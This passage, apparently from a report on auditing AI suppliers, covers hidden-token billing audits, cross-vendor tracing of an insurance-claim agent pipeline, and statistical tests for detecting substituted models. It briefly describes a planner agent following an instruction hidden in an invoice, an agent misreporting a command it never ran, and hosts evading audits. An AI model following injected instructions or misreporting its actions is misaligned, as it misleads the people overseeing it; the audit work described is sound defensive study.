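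Sun and colleagues object mainly to the billing. Customers pay the same rate for hidden tokens as for visible ones, but only the vendor counts the hidden tokens, and it earns more if the count is higher. At the 75 dollars per million tokens that the paper gives for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the planner's 4,000 hidden tokens would cost 30 cents and its 300 visible tokens just over 2 cents.

A vendor could gain in two ways, by reporting more tokens than it generated or by using a cheaper model than the one it charges for. In a simplified form of the paper's formula, which leaves out ordinary profit, the dishonest gain is:

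(reported tokens × advertised rate) − (actual tokens × cost of the model used)

Suppose the advertised rate is 1 unit per token. The vendor generates 4,000 tokens with a model that costs it half a unit per token, but reports 5,000. It gains 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 units, of which 1,000 come from the inflated count and 2,000 from the cheaper model. An audit of the count alone would miss most of the gain.

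With agents, a vendor could also bill for unnecessary model calls, padded messages between agents, or tools that it never used. Sun and colleagues argue from the vendor's incentives and do not document a vendor doing any of this. They argue for audits because the customer cannot tell whether it is happening.

### Counting tokens nobody outside can see

Sun, Wang and colleagues have proposed two ways to check the count. The first, *CoIn* (2025), requires the vendor to commit to the hidden text before anyone questions the bill.

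The vendor divides the reasoning into blocks. It uses an embedding model chosen by the auditor to convert each token and each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A token's list and its block's list together form the token's fingerprint. The vendor hashes every fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which is the root of a Merkle tree. The vendor gives the root to the auditor and can't change any fingerprint afterwards without changing the root.

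If the customer doubts the bill, the auditor asks for the fingerprints of randomly chosen tokens and the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root. For 4,000 tokens, the tree has 4,096 places at the bottom, the next power of two, and each check needs 12 neighbouring hashes. If the recalculated root matches the original, the token was part of the text the vendor committed to.

A vendor could still pad the reasoning with junk before building the tree, so CoIn also checks relevance. One small neural network scores whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores whether the block fits the answer. The audit begins with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. For the planner's 4,000 tokens, split into blocks of 512, that would be about three of the eight blocks and 150 tokens in total. If the scores are too low, the auditor samples more blocks. If no round passes,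 the auditor flags the vendor, and the customer may ask to see the original reasoning.

CoIn's best detection rate, averaged across several kinds of padding, was 94.7% when the vendor added three fabricated tokens for every real one. At that rate, the planner's 4,000 hidden tokens would be billed as 16,000. When a vendor forged 10% of the tokens, CoIn caught it only 40.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues reply that a vendor has less to gain from small inflation. This is true for a single request, but a 10% surcharge on millions of requests would be worth having.

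Honest vendors also have reason to hesitate over CoIn. It gives a vendor several chances to pass, but an honest one that fails them all may have to reveal the text it wanted to protect. Tested separately, CoIn's two relevance networks classified genuine reasoning correctly 88% and 83% of the time. Real reasoning wanders off topic, and a language model given the full text of genuine blocks that CoIn's block check had misjudged still misclassified 36.7% of them. The tests used published reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, with padding that the researchers added, and no commercial vendor took part.

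The second method estimates the hidden count from the prompt and the answer, which the customer can see. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to do this as part of a system called PALACE. The lengths of the two texts alone are a poor guide. In an experiment for *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, a simple network given only the lengths came within 25% of the true count in fewer than a third of cases. The newer PALACE system also uses the content. It sorts the prompt into mathematics, coding, medicine or general reasoning, then applies a version of the model trained for that subject.

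During training, the model's reward is 1 minus its relative error, with a minimum of zero. If the true count is 4,000 tokens and the model predicts 5,000, the error is 25% and the reward is 0.75. In the tests, Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true count, which here means between 2,680 and 5,320 tokens. Between 34% and 88% of PALACE's predictions met this standard, depending on the subject and on the small model they trained.

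That is too imprecise to dispute the bill for one claim. It works better on totals, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. For the two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues trained, the error on a whole dataset's total ranged from about 5% to 17%. An insurer could compare a month of vendor A's bills with the predictions and query the bills if the reported total was far higher.

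| Method | What the vendor must provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Fingerprints and a hash tree for each response, and answers to the auditor's requests | Misses most small inflation; can flag an honest vendor |
| PALACE | A sample of prompts, answers and full reasoning from its own models | Too imprecise for a single bill |

PALACE needs no cooperation during the audit, but it depends on the sample, which Wang and colleagues assume is verifiably genuine. If a vendor padded the reasoning in the sample, PALACE would probably learn to treat padded counts as normal. Like CoIn, PALACE has been tried only on data from the DeepSeek-R1 family.

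Even a perfect token count wouldn't help the insurer explain why the planner's payment call had an extra zero. Vendor A could have generated exactly 4,000 tokens, all relevant to the claim, and billed for exactly 4,000, so an auditor could approve the bill. CoIn's relevance check would probably score a block about the repair cost equally well whether it gave the cost as 4,200 or 42,000.

### What each side can monitor

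Vendor A can monitor the reasoning because it has the text in readable form, at least while its servers process the request. It could run software that looks for signs of confusion or deception and flags a request for review. The insurer can monitor only the summaries at best, and a summary may leave out the one sentence that showed a problem. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer has no original to compare them with.

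But A monitors only the planner. If the invoice reader wrongly returned 42,000, the planner's reasoning could be careful, honest and consistent with that figure, and A would find nothing wrong. The insurer has the invoice and could quickly find the mistake.

Conversely, the planner's reasoning might contain a doubt about the amount that never reached the payment call. A's software could detect the doubt, but A would not know whether the insurer had a reviewer model later in the pipeline to catch the problem, or whether money had already left the account. The insurer would know both of these things but would not know about the doubt. If the insurer had an agreement that A keep no data, A could detect the doubt only while the request was running.

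After the overpayment, the insurer could send vendor A the correct amount and the encrypted block, and ask it to look for where the figure changed. The vendor would also need to know which requests belonged to this claim and in what order they came.

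## Following one request across several vendors

Vendor A's servers answer many customers at once, so A can find its part of the disputed claim only if both companies recorded the same identifier for it. Tracing, which software companies have used for years to follow a single request through many programs, provides that identifier. Some companies now use it for AI agents. If a company along the way doesn't take part, the trace stops there.

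### Logs, spans and traces

A log is a list of timestamped entries that a program writes about its own work, such as "14:02:11 payment sent". Entries for different claims are mixed together in time order, so a reader can pick out one claim only if each entry includes something like a claim number. A span is the record of one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. It has a name, a start time, an end time and an outcome, and can have other fields. A trace is the set of all spans for one request, with links that show which step started which.

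When the claim arrives, the insurer's software creates a random trace identifier and opens the first span. Each later step opens its own span, which has its own identifier and records the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. When a step calls another program, it sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request. The receiving program opens a span under the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as the parent. Each program sends its finished spans to a store, where software arranges them into a tree.

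Programs from different companies need a common format for passing trace identifiers to each other. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a short line called traceparent in the header of a web request. It contains the trace identifier, the parent identifier and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording.

A program that doesn't support Trace Context ignores the line and answers as usual. Nobody gets an error message, and the trace has no spans from that program. A program that does support it may still report its spans only to its own company's store. Vendor A could therefore record the insurer's trace identifier without showing the insurer any spans. That would still help with the overpayment, because the insurer could give A the identifier and A could look up every request that belonged to the claim.

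### The claim, span by span

Suppose the insurer's harness records one span for the whole claim and one for each call it makes. The trace would look like this, with invented times.

| Span | Parent | Step | Seconds from start | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Settle the claim | 0.0–29.0 | Insurer |
| 2 | 1 | Planner asks for the invoice fields | 0.1–4.1 | Vendor A |
| 3 | 1 | Invoice reader returns the fields | 4.2–7.2 | Host H |
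| 4 | 1 | Planner asks for a price check | 7.3–10.3 | Vendor A |
| 5 | 1 | Price checker returns an opinion. **The trace stops here: request and reply only** | 10.4–19.4 | Vendor C |
| 6 | 1 | Planner drafts the decision | 19.5–23.5 | Vendor A |
| 7 | 1 | Reviewer model approves the draft | 23.6–26.6 | Vendor D |
| 8 | 1 | Planner generates the payment call | 26.7–28.7 | Vendor A |
| 9 | 1 | Harness executes the payment | 28.8–29.0 | Insurer |

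Spans 2 to 9 all have span 1 as their parent because the harness makes every call. Other companies' machines did the work for 28 of the 29 seconds.

The calls to vendor A, host H and vendor D are single exchanges with a model, but vendor C's agent may have taken many steps in its nine seconds. If C uses tracing, its own store has spans for these steps, perhaps with span 5 as their parent, but the insurer has only the question sent to C, the opinion C returned and the time between them.

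With little extra work, the harness can make C's records easier to find later by recording C's A2A task identifier in span 5 and sending C the trace identifier with the request. In a dispute, C could then go straight to the right records, if it had kept them and was willing to look.

### The fields of a span

A span's fields are useful across vendors only if everyone gives them the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides software and formats for tracing, publishes shared names, which it calls "semantic conventions". Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools. These are the main fields for an investigation.

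| Field | What it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of step, such as a chat, an agent call or a tool call | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The provider, as far as the recording software can tell | Required for model calls |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the operator asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model named in connection with the reply | Recommended |
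| `gen_ai.response.id` | The reply's own identifier | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Token counts | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | The instructions, the text sent and the text returned | Only if the operator opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The details of a tool call and its result | Only if the operator opts in |

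The reply identifier gives the insurer another way to point vendor A to a particular request if A ignores Trace Context.

The provider field can name the wrong company. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format so that customers can use OpenAI's client software with other companies' models, and the conventions warn that the recorded provider "may differ from the actual model provider". The span for the invoice reader could therefore name OpenAI, although vendor B developed the model and host H ran it. The server address would probably identify the host.

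The opt-in fields matter most for explaining the 42,000 euros. According to OpenTelemetry, recording software should not capture instructions, messages or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. With the default settings, the insurer's nine spans would show which models it had asked for, how long each took and how many tokens it used, but no euro amounts. The trace would therefore not show where the 4,200 on the invoice became the 42,000 in the bank record. To capture that content, the insurer would have to opt in before the claim arrives.

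The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company that follows them, lists changes to the AI fields in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and split the span for an agent call into two types, one for a remote agent, such as vendor C's, and one for an agent within the same program. In May 2026 all of this had the status "Development", which means names and meanings may change.

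Version 1.42 later moved the AI conventions into their own repository. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI gateways, reports that the new repository still labelled them "Development". Older recording software is supposed to keep using the names from version 1.36 or earlier until someone switches it over. Two parts of one pipeline can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's rules but use different names for the same thing. An auditor who searched only for `gen_ai.provider.name` could miss half the model calls.

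### Where to put the recorder

The insurer can record from inside the agent's code, at a gateway, or from the operating system and the edge of its network.

A library inside the harness is best placed to record the work's purpose. It can record that the planner asked for a price check, which agent received the task and what the planner generated next. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that such a record contains what the software reported, which may differ from what the machine did. A coding agent may report that it ran a command when the command never started. Its tool may also start another program or contact a server that nobody declared. At the insurer, span 9 might record one call to the payment function even though a timeout led the function to send the payment twice.

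When calls to models and tools pass through a gateway, it records them all in one format without relying on each team to add the right code. It can also block calls, but for tracing it only needs to copy them. If the harness changed 4200.0 to 42000 between two calls, a gateway that kept content would show 4200.0 arriving from host H and 42000 leaving for vendor A. This would narrow the fault down to the insurer's own software, but not to the code responsible, because the gateway doesn't record what runs between calls.

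The gateway doesn't record calls that bypass it. For example, a developer might connect directly to vendor D for a test and forget to remove the connection. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) concede that their gateway gives no direct sign of this. An analyst could at most notice that an expected tool is missing from the records.

Monitoring from the operating system doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so an agent can't keep a file access out of the record merely by failing to report it. On Linux, an administrator can do this with eBPF, a feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight, a system that Wong and Chen compare with their own, uses eBPF to observe both an agent's traffic with its model and its effects on the machine.

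But the operating system tracks processes and files, not insurance claims. If two agents share a process, the process number doesn't show which of them opened the invoice. A recorder at the network edge captures even less, because encryption usually leaves only addresses, times and amounts of data visible. It could show that the insurer's server was in contact with vendor C for nine seconds, which span 5 already shows.

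ExecWeave tries to match the commands an agent reports with the processes that ran on the machine. For each reported command, it looks for a process that started at about the right time with a matching program and command line. If exactly one fits, it records a link and marks it as inferred. If several fit, it records no link, because Wong and Chen prefer a missing link to a wrong one, which could attribute one agent's actions to another.

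In the paper's tests, ExecWeave abstained when it had several candidate processes. But if the true process was missing from the record and one other process fit, it accepted the wrong one. Missing processes are a problem for its simpler collector, which works on several operating systems but checks only at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two checks.

This collector also slowed three test workloads by medians ranging from 62.3% to 408.8%, so a job that normally takes 10 seconds would take between about 16 and 51 seconds. These figures come from one version of the software on Linux, and they don't measure the overhead of eBPF. For the insurer, recording in the harness and at a gateway seems the better use of money. Operating-system records are more useful when an agent can run commands or edit files.

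None of these positions gives the insurer a view of vendor C's machines.

### Identical logs under different instructions

Even a complete trace may not show whose instructions an agent was following. Suppose the claims department asks the planner to settle a claim, while the fraud department asks the same planner to review the garage's past prices. Both jobs need invoices and price checks. If the planner works on both at once and sends an invoice to the wrong company, the insurer will want to know which job it was sent for.

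Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, define a delegation as a lasting permission that a person or service gives an agent. One delegation may cover many separate traces, and one trace may contain work under several delegations. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for agent systems, cites this result as a reason to attach more than trace identifiers to each call.

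Let E be the recorded events, R the links between them (which step started which), and *attr* the recorded details of each event, such as the user, the tool and the file. Let D be the delegations, and A the assignment of each event to a delegation. The proposition is that if *attr* contains nothing about delegations, two different assignments A and A′ can produce exactly the same record:

record(A) = record(A′) = (E, R, *attr*), although A ≠ A′

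The proof is to take any such record and reassign one of its events from one delegation to another. This changes the assignment but not the record, because the record doesn't depend on the assignment. With two delegations and five events, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and all of them give the same record.

The paper's first example doesn't illustrate this properly, because its two supposedly different assignments are identical. The example groups six events in the office tools Drive, Slack and Confluence, once by trace and once by tool, but every Drive event is in the first trace and every other event is in the second. The proposition still holds, since moving any single event would give a different assignment.

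A later example in the paper works better. One agent, acting for one user, reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. The logs are consistent with counting these actions as one job if they are grouped by time, two if grouped by tool (the document work and the Slack work), or five if grouped by trace.

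The result depends heavily on its assumption that the logs contain nothing about delegations, and an operator can add a log field that records them. Mishra and Sharad say an ordinary session number isn't enough. A retry may open a new session for the same job, agents on different systems may each open their own, and a flat number can't show that one agent passed part of its task to another.

Under a proposal for agent networking in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, each call would carry the ID of the user who delegated the work. The ID would travel in Baggage, a W3C format for sending extra values alongside Trace Context. This would distinguish the claims department's job from the fraud department's if different people had started them, but not two jobs that the same person gave to the same agent.

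Mishra and Sharad's solution is a gateway that issues an identifier for each delegation and ties it to a logged-in user or service. The gateway attaches the identifier to every tool call and records which delegation led to which. It translates the tools' many operations into four basic ones (read, write, share and invoke) so an analyst can search across all the tools. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it "unbound" or "unknown" so nobody mistakes it for a call that didn't need one.

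Mishra and Sharad tested this on simulated data with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. The actions of a typical delegation were spread over 35 unconnected groups of events in one workflow and 55 in another, but formed a single group in the third. The researchers describe their settings as a stress test, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is in real companies.

A delegation identifier would show the insurer that the payment belonged to the claims department's job, but not whether anyone intended the payment. If the garage had hidden an instruction to the planner in its invoice and the planner had followed it, the gateway would record the resulting calls under the same delegation as the legitimate ones. The work of Vendor C's own agents would appear under that delegation only if Vendor C kept passing the identifier on.

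### When a supplier says "everything is logged"

An investigator may still have a lot to do even when everything is logged. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which six agents help engineers monitor computer systems. One agent splits up an engineer's question, and the others generate queries, match data formats, draw charts and decide which old traces to delete. A tracing library built on OpenTelemetry records each agent's model and tool calls.

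But each agent writes to its own log, so following a question from one agent to the next means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. Siddharth and colleagues say that passing the trace context through A2A would let someone follow the question directly. They name only five of the six agents as starting the tracing library, leaving out the one that generates data schemas, which takes part in the paper's main example. One company built all six agents, so trade secrets and contracts didn't cause these gaps. At the insurer, the separate logs would belong to different companies.

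Joined logs may still lack what an investigator needs to judge a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) observes that many logging systems keep enough information to repeat a decision but not enough to assess whether it was made properly. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.72, the threshold for review is 0.75, and the payment later turns out to be fraudulent. A log entry with the score and the word "passed" is accurate, but an investigator also needs the threshold, the rule that applied it and the reasons for choosing that threshold for this type of payment.

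Span 7 of the insurer's trace has the same weakness. It shows that vendor D's model approved the draft, but by default it doesn't include the instructions the insurer gave that model. If someone has since rewritten those instructions, the insurer may not be able to tell whether it had asked the model to compare the amount with the invoice.

Solozobov lists six kinds of information that a decision record should contain: the context, the logic, the boundaries with other systems, signs of the decision's quality, any human override, and the timing. According to Solozobov, a system of fixed rules can routinely supply five of the six, while a system of agents can't fully supply any. Agents divide a decision among themselves, leave the evidence in different places and make it unclear who was responsible. When they delegate across commercial APIs, the evidence connecting a decision to the people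 accountable for it can disappear.

Those ratings are Solozobov's own analysis rather than measurements of working systems, and a score of zero seems too harsh for the insurer. The insurer can record when it took each step, which version of its payment rules it used, and that there was no human override. It only lacks access to the logic inside the vendors' models and agents.

An insurer can test a supplier's assurance by picking an old claim at random and asking for its complete record. A linked trace that includes the amounts and instructions supports the assurance. If the supplier instead sends six files and a list of timestamps, the insurer learns that the records are inadequate before it has an overpayment to investigate.

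### The price of keeping the text

The obvious remedy, turning on all the opt-in fields and keeping everything, would put sensitive data in the record. For a car repair claim, the record would include the policyholder's name, address, number plate and bank details, and perhaps an account of who was injured. It would also include vendor C's pricing opinions, which C may regard as confidential. The people who maintain the tracing system could read all of this, although most of them only need to know why a request was slow.

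The spans also repeat text, because a model usually receives the earlier conversation again with every call and `gen_ai.input.messages` holds everything it received. If the planner's first input is 2,000 tokens long and each of the next three is 500 tokens longer than the one before, the four spans contain 2,000 + 2,500 + 3,000 + 3,500 = 11,000 tokens, even though the last input alone contains the whole conversation. The policyholder's address is stored four times, and anyone who has to delete it must find every copy.

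OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data keep the text in a separate store and put only a reference in the span. Engineers could then read the timings, while only a few investigators had access to the claims. The conventions don't yet define a common format for these references, so another company's software may not be able to use them to find the text.

The insurer could also record less. Mishra and Sharad designed their gateway to work without reading prompts or the contents of tool calls, which protects policyholders but leaves out the claim amount. If the insurer added one field of its own to each span, for the amount going in and coming out, it could find where 4,200 became 42,000 without recording names or the invoice image.

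Such a field only helps with errors the insurer anticipated. If vendor C's agent had objected to the price in a sentence that the planner ignored, the amounts would all look consistent and the objection would appear only in the text. Keeping the full text of one claim in twenty would cost less than keeping it all, but there would be only a 5% chance that the sample included this claim.

Keeping the full text of every claim for a limited time seems a better compromise, as long as the period is long enough for errors to be found. The accounts department found the overpayment at the end of the month. If the insurer had deleted its texts after two weeks, the text of the overpaid claim might well have been gone by then.

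Tracing can also give another company a copy of the data. If the insurer sends its spans to a hosted tracing service, that service receives material from the whole claim, including parts that vendors A, C and D never received. The insurer would have to include the service in its inventory and contracts. Values in Baggage can also pass between companies, so a user identifier that the insurer added for its own records could end up in vendor C's logs unless the gateway removed it.

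## Testing whether the named model is the one that answers

Span 3 in the trace of the disputed claim contains the model name that host H returned, but that name is only H's own statement. Model substitution means serving a model other than the one named, or an altered version of the named model. An operator with black-box access can look for substitution only in the replies.

The obvious reason for a host to replace the model a customer requested is to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more innocent reason, which is that a host may send requests to another version with spare capacity when the requested model is overloaded.

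### What counts as a different model

The simplest substitution is a smaller model from the same family, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in place of the 405-billion one. A host can also substitute a model from a different family. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of companies that resell access to well-known models, in which 45.8% of 24 tested endpoints failed an identity check. In one case, an endpoint labelled GPT-5 was running the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B.

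Other substitutions keep most of the original model. A compressed, or quantised, copy stores each weight with fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but slightly changes its replies. A fine-tuned derivative is the original model after further training, which might improve its coding or remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. With mixed routing, the host sends some requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one.

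A host can also alter the model's replies without changing its weights. It might add a system prompt, turn off the model's reasoning, or raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes make a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests for any observable difference in behaviour, including one caused by a hidden system prompt. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model by its family and size, so a compressed copy is still the same model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a list of permitted configurations to each claim about a model. For Qwen3.5-27B, it permits the developer's official 8-bit copy but treats the official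 4-bit copy as a substitute.

A list of this kind seems the most useful for a buyer, because statistical tests can show that replies differ but not whether the host was allowed to change them. The insurer's contract with H could specify the hash of vendor B's weights, the number of bits per weight, the temperature and any instructions H may add. If H then ran a 4-bit copy instead, it would be in breach even if every invoice field was correct.

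### Why one answer is not enough

Cai and colleagues state the problem in terms of probabilities. Let x be a prompt and y a reply. P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the promised model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the host's service does. If the host is honest, then for every prompt the customer might send:

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

The customer can't see either probability, only samples from them. Since a model can give many different replies to one prompt, a single odd reply proves very little. Switching off the randomness doesn't solve this, because different chips and software round numbers differently, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Cai and colleagues switched it off for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, and found that the services' outputs never exactly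 matched those of the researchers' own copies.

Simpler methods are also weak. Models asked to identify themselves usually gave their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or compression. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama often changed even the family it gave. Classifiers trained to distinguish compressed from original models by their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely differed between original and compressed models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%.

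Statistical comparison needs a trusted reference. Vendor B's published weights provide one for the invoice reader. The insurer has no reference for the planner, so it could only test whether the planner has changed since an earlier date. But if the insurer bought the planner through a reseller, it could use Vendor A's API as the reference.

### The maximum mean discrepancy test

If two sets of replies come from the same model, a reply should resemble those in the other set as much as those in its own. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this idea into a test based on a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The insurer could apply the test to host H as follows.

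1. Run vendor B's published weights on a machine the insurer controls, with the settings that H promises.
2. Write 25 prompts and collect 10 replies to each from both machines, with at most 50 tokens per reply. That makes 250 replies from each.
3. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. The similarity k is the share of positions at which both replies have the same token.
4. Average k over pairs within the reference set, over pairs within H's set, and over pairs with one reply from each. Then calculate the squared discrepancy:

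   MMD² = (average k within reference) + (average k within H) − 2 × (average k across)

5. Mix all the replies to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the result. Repeat this 1,000 times to see how large a discrepancy chance alone produces.

Suppose the three averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.54. The squared discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.64 − 1.08 = 0.16. If only 12 of the 1,000 random splits give 0.16 or more, the p-value is about 0.012. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the insurer would conclude that H's replies differ from the reference, but about one in 20 audits of an honest host would also produce a false alarm.

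Gao and colleagues tried the test on compressed or watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models (watermarking alters a model so that its text carries a hidden statistical mark). With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest alteration, which replaced 32-bit weights with 16-bit ones. When they compared 13 models with one another, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters.

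"Model Equality Testing" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of which gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' replies differed more from the genuine model's than a different model's would have. A host could cause a gap that large by applying the sampling settings incorrectly, so the size of the gap doesn't reveal its cause.

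Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same method. For smaller models in 8-bit form, they caught fewer than 20% of substitutions, and often only about 5%, which is what false alarms alone would produce. A pass is weak evidence until the operator has measured the test's detection rate on the operator's own model. The insurer could make a 4-bit copy of vendor B's weights and count how often the test detects it.

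The choice of prompts matters too. If the insurer sends clean invoices, the genuine model and a cheap substitute may both return the right four fields every time, and the test will find no difference. Asking for a 50-token description of the damage leaves more room for variation, but H could recognise such an unusual request and send it to the genuine model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion.

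### Catching a host that substitutes one request in ten

Mixed routing is harder to detect. If H sends a fraction e of requests to another model, whose probabilities are P_alt, the insurer receives a mixture:

P_actual = (1 − e) × P_spec + e × P_alt

If a fraction e of responses come from an alternative model, the output distribution differs from the promised one by e × (P_alt − P_spec), where P_alt and P_spec are the distributions of the alternative and promised models. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is therefore e² times what it would be if every response came from the alternative model. With e = 0.1, it is 1% of that value.

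The chance variation in the squared discrepancy is roughly inversely proportional to the number of replies, so the insurer needs about 100 times as many replies to detect a signal 1% as large with the same clarity. If 250 replies from H are enough to detect full substitution, detecting 10% substitution takes about 25,000, which raises the cost of an audit from one dollar to a hundred. Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method when a host chooses a model at random for each session.

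Experiments fit this pattern. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the replies from 70-billion-weight Llama models with replies from compressed models, the detection rate fell to about 5%. Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with its cheaper version, GPT-4o-mini. The squared distance they measured, in units of 0.00001, was 6.7 when GPT-4o-mini answered every request and 0.75 when it answered none. For an equal mixture, the e² rule predicts 0.75 + 0.25 × (6.7 − 0.75), or about 2.2. They measured 2.5, and the mixture passed the test. They argue that a host benefits less from cheating if it has to serve the genuine model so often, but saving money on half its requests would still give a host good reason to try it.

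As with any repeated query, even 25,000 replies wouldn't show which model read the disputed invoice last month.

### Ranks, fingerprints and repeatable errors

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test (RUT) needs only one reply from the host per prompt, so an auditor can send ordinary questions that don't look like an audit. The auditor also generates m replies to each prompt with its own copy of the named model, the reference model. To score a reply, the auditor finds each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of those ranks. A higher score means the reply is more surprising under the reference model.

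The rank r shows where the host's reply falls among the local ones:

r = (local scores below the host's + U × local scores equal to it) ÷ m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If H's reply scores higher than 47 of 50 local replies and ties with none, r = 0.94. One rank is not enough to detect a substitute model. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the host is running the named model, but may bunch at one end if it is running a substitute.

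The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. With n ranks sorted from lowest to highest, it calculates:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

For four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, giving an ω² of 0.02. If H's ranks were 0.80, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, ω² would be 0.84. A real audit would use many more prompts. The method suits open-weight models such as vendor B's because the auditor needs the reference model's token probabilities.

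A fingerprint test finds which known model best matches a service, instead of comparing the service with one reference. Wang and colleagues describe LLMmap, which uses the replies to eight crafted queries to distinguish 42 model versions. Another method, KBF, uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues compared these methods using the AUC, the probability that a method rates a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. LLMmap scored 0.877 when the substitute came from another family but 0.497 when it came from the same developer. KBF scored 0.552 when the substitute came from another family and 0.976 when it came from the same developer. Using both might therefore catch more substitutions, but either method could then wrongly flag an honest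 host.

### Testing agents by their choice of tools

The planner mostly returns tool calls, which leave little text to compare. Wang and colleagues' AgentProv instead tests which tool a model chooses. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and makes a neutral request. Different models tend to choose differently because of their training. AgentProv shuffles the tools and gives them similar descriptions, so position and wording shouldn't decide the choice.

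A full audit uses 20 such situations with 50 queries each, or 1,000 queries, and costs less than a dollar. The auditor records how often each tool was chosen, then adds up the squared differences between the service and the reference:

T = Σ (reference's share for each tool − service's share)²

Random reshuffling then shows how large T could be by chance. If the reference picked three email services in 60%, 30% and 10% of queries and the tested service picked them in 40%, 40% and 20%, that situation would add 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 to T. The published formula first divides the shares by the number of situations, which changes the scale but not the decision.

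Wang and colleagues compared 36 open-weight models, each with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in all 630 possible pairs. AgentProv, the MMD test and RUT each told every pair apart. AgentProv also told nine OpenAI models apart and matched each with the same model on the reseller OpenRouter.

AgentProv raised fewer false alarms than the text-based tests when a host added a hidden system prompt. The researchers gave five models three system prompts each and kept the weights the same, so any alarm was false. In 15 trials, the MMD test raised 10 false alarms, RUT raised 8, and AgentProv raised 1. For three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space made the MMD test raise a false alarm.

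On nine OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models, AgentProv passed seven, RUT passed two and the MMD test passed one. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, a sign that the host had added its own instructions. Nobody outside the hosts knows which models were running, so these results can't show which test was right. Wang and colleagues state that a failed test doesn't prove the host substituted another model.

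A host could also train a substitute to copy the genuine model's choices. The researchers trained a small Qwen model this way. It passed on the situations used in training but failed on new ones, so an auditor should keep some situations secret and replace them regularly.

### Allowing for honest changes

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, permitted changes of settings often altered a coding agent's behaviour more than substituting a different model did. They measured how far the behaviour of services claiming to run Qwen3.5-27B was from that model's default behaviour. Three permitted changes shifted it by 4.6 to 13.5 units, while three altered models shifted it by only 1.7 to 3.1, so no single threshold can accept the permitted changes and reject the altered models.

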